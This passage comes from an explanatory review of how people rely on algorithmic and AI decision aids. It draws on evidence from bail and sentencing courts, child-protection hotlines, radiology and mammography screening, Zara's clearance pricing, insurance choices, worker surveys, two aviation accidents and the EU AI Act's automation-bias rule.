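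The researchers also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if a rule had chosen between the person's answer and the AI's. The rule took the AI's answer whenever the AI gave one option a much higher probability than the next, and otherwise kept the person's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. There would have been much less underreliance, as the share of right AI answers accepted would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%, but slightly more overreliance, as the share of wrong ones corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The calculation used answers people had already given, so nobody has shown that people would answer as carefully if they knew the machine might overrule them.

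## Records, surveys and accident investigations from real use

Judges, social workers and shop managers who use decision aids at work differ from laboratory participants because their mistakes have real consequences, they have years of practice, and they often know things the aid does not, such as how frightened a caller sounded. Researchers can study these conditions in records of the workers' decisions, and can see whether people use an aid differently after months or years, but they often can't tell which decisions were right.

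### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial. The judge releases 80 and detains 20, and police later arrest eight of the 80 for new offences. If two of the 20 would also have offended, the detained group was no more dangerous than the released one. But if ten would have, the judge noticed something important that the algorithm didn't account for. The court's records would be the same in both cases, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released.

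Economists call this the *selective labels problem*. In bail decisions, it affects only cases where a judge detains someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing. When a judge releases someone whom the algorithm recommended detaining, the outcome becomes known, so only the judge's lenient mistakes are visible.

Differences between judges partly solve this problem. If a court assigns cases by rota, a lenient judge will release many people like those a strict judge detains, and the behaviour of the people released suggests what the strict judge's detainees would have done if released. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that such methods give averages for a population, not the right answer in each case.

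In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) developed methods for handling the missing outcomes in bail decisions. They found that 90% of judges made worse predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random ones. However, a judge may have reasons for an override that have nothing to do with prediction.

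### Judges with risk scores

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a policy change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Kentucky scores defendants on facts such as earlier failures to appear in court. At the time, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. Judges could already see these risk levels before June 2011, when the state began recommending that they not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants.

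Decisions without money bail became 50% more common among these defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. But the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of the rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored it. To estimate how often they had, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The change in judges' decisions at this boundary after the policy suggested that they had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made decisions without money bail 30% to 40% more common among defendants close to the high-risk cutoff.

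The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, so a judge interested only in prediction should have given it no weight, as with the randomly placed label on the rental site. Albright suggests that it changed who takes the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed official advice can share the responsibility with whoever designed it, rather than bear it alone. Judges may also have treated the recommendation as a statement of how much risk the state was willing to accept, which would be a legitimate reason to follow it.

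Blame also helps explain how elected judges respond to recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the number of defendants who misbehaved before trial changed little. Experiments can easily miss this motive because few laboratory participants have a career to protect.

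Virginia judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores, without any clear benefit to the public. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied scores that the state's courts began using for sentencing in the early 2000s. The tool recommended an alternative to prison or jail for people convicted of nonviolent felonies who scored below a cutoff. People just below the cutoff are almost the same as people just above it, so a sudden difference in their sentences is good evidence that the recommendation had an effect. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended it.

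Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the scores were introduced. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, because judges became harsher with high scorers and more lenient with low scorers. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety.

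The defendants' age accounts for part of this. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After judges began receiving the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Simulations suggest it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

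In showing this leniency, the judges were considering blame as well as risk, but the score measured only risk. A judge could therefore agree entirely with the score and still reject the recommendation, so counting every rejection as underreliance would be misleading. Other uses of discretion are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores.

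### A fault in child-protection scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania created a natural test of whether professionals resist wrong advice. From August 2016, staff on Allegheny County's child-protection hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation as "mandatory", although staff could still decline it with a supervisor's approval. The fault made some of the scores they saw too high or too low.

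De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did. Staff investigated 66% of all the calls that their screens marked as mandatory, but only 57% of the marked calls that the correct score would not have marked. Since the 66% includes these mistaken marks, the gap between correctly and mistakenly marked calls was larger than nine points.

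Staff corrected more clearly for displayed scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score.

Staff need not have noticed that a score was faulty. They had heard the call, could look up the family's history in the county's data system, where the information was still correct, and had learned the job before the tool existed. By relying on these, they would often have investigated the right families without paying much attention to the score. But the tool did have some influence. Among calls with a correct score in the mandatory range, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, while the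 share for all calls stayed at around 45%.

The 57% is not an error rate, so it is not directly comparable to the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed in Skitka's flight task. Many of the faulty scores were only slightly off, so a family wrongly marked "mandatory" might have had a correct score of 17 and still needed a visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues also count a score as wrong when it differs from the recalculated one, which is itself only a prediction.

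There is some evidence that the staff judged well. Among the visited families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families whose calls the staff turned away, so the county does not know how many of them needed help.

### Doctors combining an AI's prediction with their own knowledge

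Radiologists also have information that an AI may lack, such as a patient's symptoms and laboratory results. Agarwal and colleagues tested how well 227 professional radiologists combined this information with an AI's assessments. The experiment used past cases, so the answers did not affect any patient's treatment. However, the screen resembled the ones radiologists normally use, and participants were about as accurate as the doctors who had first read the same X-rays. The researchers avoided the missing-outcome problem by using the average judgment of five chest specialists as the right answer for every patient.

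The AI, which was given only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's prediction narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. They became more accurate when the AI rated a disease as very unlikely, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

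Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both had examined the same image. Underweighting the prediction would by itself only have reduced its benefit. Counting the same information twice can make decisions worse, as in the model by Amin and colleagues, even if a person also underweights the AI.

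Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 50% because of a shadow on an X-ray, and the AI flags the same shadow. If the flag were independent evidence, it would triple the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Since the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, the flag should raise the odds only to 1.2:1, or about 55%. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent but, being sceptical of the AI, gives it half its proper weight would multiply the odds by the square root of three, about 1.7, and end at 63%, which is still too high.

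Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases would be best handled either by the AI alone or by a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist with AI help.

Results from live breast screening are more encouraging. Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, without calling back more women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment.

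After a radiologist judged a scan normal, the German system showed an alert if the AI had rated the scan highly suspicious. Radiologists received alerts on 3,959 scans and changed their assessment on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected nearly three quarters of the alerts, which could reflect good judgment or underreliance. It is hard to tell which, because women whose radiologist rejected the alert usually did not have the tests that would have shown whether the radiologist was right.

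Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI and counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which radiologists had missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain the difference, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI was no worse. The AI also determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, so the trial tested a way of organising screening more than how individual doctors use advice. A screening programme can benefit from a good AI even if its radiologists combine evidence badly.

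### Shop managers and price recommendations

A shop knows what it earned at the price it charged, but not what it would have earned at a different price. The fashion retailer Zara got some evidence on this from a 2008 pilot, where software that recommended clearance prices raised clearance revenue by about 6%. The company then expected managers to follow the software willingly, because their pay rose with the revenue they generated.

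*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined how often Zara's managers followed software's price recommendations during the winter 2010 sales in 56 countries. Managers charged the recommended price in 61.0% of cases in countries where Zara owned the shops and in 46.4% where a franchise owned them. When they departed from the recommendation, they usually charged less. Often they cut a price that the software had recommended leaving unchanged.

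Before the software arrived, managers had usually cut a price if the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales, and they seem to have kept this habit. In countries with Zara-owned shops, each extra week that the stock would take to sell out was associated with a 2.3% rise in the probability that managers rejected the recommended price. But a shop can earn more by leaving some stock unsold. Selling 80 coats at €50, for example, brings in €4,000, while selling 100 at €35 brings in €3,500.

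Zara's software was designed for the same goal its managers had, which was not true of the risk scores given to Virginia's judges. The managers' rejections of the software's recommendations are therefore better evidence of underreliance than the judges' departures from the scores. Some individual rejections may still have been right, since a manager might know about a local event that was missing from the software's data.

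Zara later changed the managers' screens to draw attention to revenue. Showing the revenue figure that the software was trying to maximise had no significant effect on how often managers followed its recommendations. When Zara added a reference point that made the figure easier to interpret, franchise managers followed the recommendations more often, by 9.5 percentage points. Zara didn't introduce these changes at random, so other events could have contributed, but the result fits the idea that managers had ignored a goal they could not easily see.

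Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca note that their records do not include the price a manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation, so the 61.0% could overstate the software's influence. The effects of workload can also be mistaken for a decision about whether to follow advice. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* describes research on hotels in which managers received so many price recommendations that they found it difficult to adjust their prices.

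### Who seeks advice about health insurance

Choices between insurance plans are easier to judge, because a plan's rules determine what a given set of drugs would cost under it, even if the person doesn't choose it. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale used this fact in a randomised trial with 1,185 older Californians who were choosing prescription drug insurance for the following year (*How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, 2019).

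One group received links to public information. A second used an online tool that showed each plan's official quality rating and what the plan would cost them given their own prescriptions. A third used the same tool with an "expert" score out of 100 for each plan and a "recommended for you" label on the top three. The score was calculated only from the cost and the quality rating, which the second group could also see, so it added no new information about the plans, only a suggestion of how much each criterion should count. Both versions of the tool listed the plans in the same order, so the order can't explain any difference between these two groups.

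In the group with public information, 28% of people changed plan. The tool without scores raised this by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the tool with scores raised it by 8 points. People with the scores also reduced their expected costs by an average of $94 more than the group with public information. It is less clear that they followed the recommendations, because the increase in the share who ended up in a top-three plan could have been due to chance.

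With the scores, the share of people who spent more than an hour choosing rose from 75% to about 83%, and people used the tool more intensively than those without the scores. If they had accepted the recommendations to avoid thinking, one would expect them to have spent less time and used the tool less.

The trial also shows who chooses to use a decision aid, which is hard to learn in a laboratory, where everyone receives the advice the experimenter assigns. Only 4% of the 29,451 people invited took part. Bundorf and colleagues used the trial's results to predict how much each invited person would have responded to the tool, and found that those likely to respond most were the least likely to sign up. Among those who signed up, people who would probably have changed plan anyway were more likely to use the tool. Offering good advice to everyone may therefore do little for the people whose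 choices it would change most.

### What workers report about themselves

Surveys can cover many more kinds of work than a single company's records. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks. For each, they rated their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task unaided, and reported whether they had thought critically while using the AI.

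Survey respondents reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks. They were less likely to do so when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. The survey cannot establish that trust in AI causes overreliance.

Lee and colleagues did not observe how the workers used the AI's answers, whether those answers were right, or what the workers would have produced alone. Checking less carefully is sensible if the AI is good at a task and dangerous if it is not, but the workers' survey answers would look the same in both cases. Lee and colleagues also point out that someone who uses an AI's text without editing it may have judged it carefully first.

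People can also be wrong about what influenced them. Few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent's recommendation when explaining their choices, although it had strongly influenced them. If the workers in this survey were equally unaware, those who relied on AI most might not have said so. Each worker chose which tasks to describe and supplied all the ratings, so one who wanted to seem careful could have reported both doubts about the AI and a lot of critical thinking.

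The survey is more useful for describing how people check an AI's work. In their comments, 125 of the 319 respondents described testing the AI's output against clear requirements, such as whether a program ran without errors, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. Only 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI had cited.

### Two accidents with opposite mistakes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot system had classified the jet as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the aircraft an electronic identification request, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules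 allowed.

The crew followed a wrong classification, but ignoring a correct one could have killed them. When one mistake would do more harm than the other, it can make sense to act on a warning that is probably false, as with the umbrella in the earlier example. This decision was so dangerous because acting on a false warning would also kill people, and the crew had little means of telling whether the classification was right.

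The investigators found several causes besides the crew's trust in the machine. The criteria for classifying an object as a missile were too broad, because they covered the many types in use worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq. Crews had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, but the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

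The collision near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 happened after a crew rejected correct automated advice. A Russian passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying towards each other at the same height. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (2004) reconstructed the last minute. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their onboard collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the Boeing's system told its crew to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the conflict, but the controller repeated the instruction and the crew continued down. The Boeing's crew followed their system's instruction and also descended. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

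The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advice, so that one climbs while the other descends. If one crew ignores its advice, it can become dangerous for the other crew to follow theirs. The controller could not see what the systems had advised. He was working alone at two workstations, maintenance had disabled some of the radar system's usual functions, and he noticed the danger late.

The investigators again looked beyond the crew and found that international rules and the airline's instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory about what to do when a controller and the onboard collision-avoidance system disagreed. The Russian jet's flight manual described following air traffic control as one of the most important protections against a collision, and it called the onboard system an additional aid. The crew had already begun to descend when the conflicting advice arrived,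 and had no time to work out which instruction was right. International rules changed after the accident to make clear that pilots must follow the onboard system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

Someone who studied only the Patriot case might conclude that crews should learn to doubt their machines, rather than obey them as the Überlingen case alone might suggest. Detailed investigations like these can show that a particular mistake is possible and reveal contributing causes that an experimenter would not have thought to include, such as missing radio equipment or a contradictory manual. They can't show how common the mistake is, which is also true of the investigation into the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*.

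Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. Several things went wrong in each accident, so it is difficult to say how much difference a more sceptical Patriot crew or a more trusting Russian crew would have made without the other failures.

### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias". They must also be able to disregard or override the output. The article does not mention underreliance, although that was the more obvious problem among Zara's managers.

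This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed it (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
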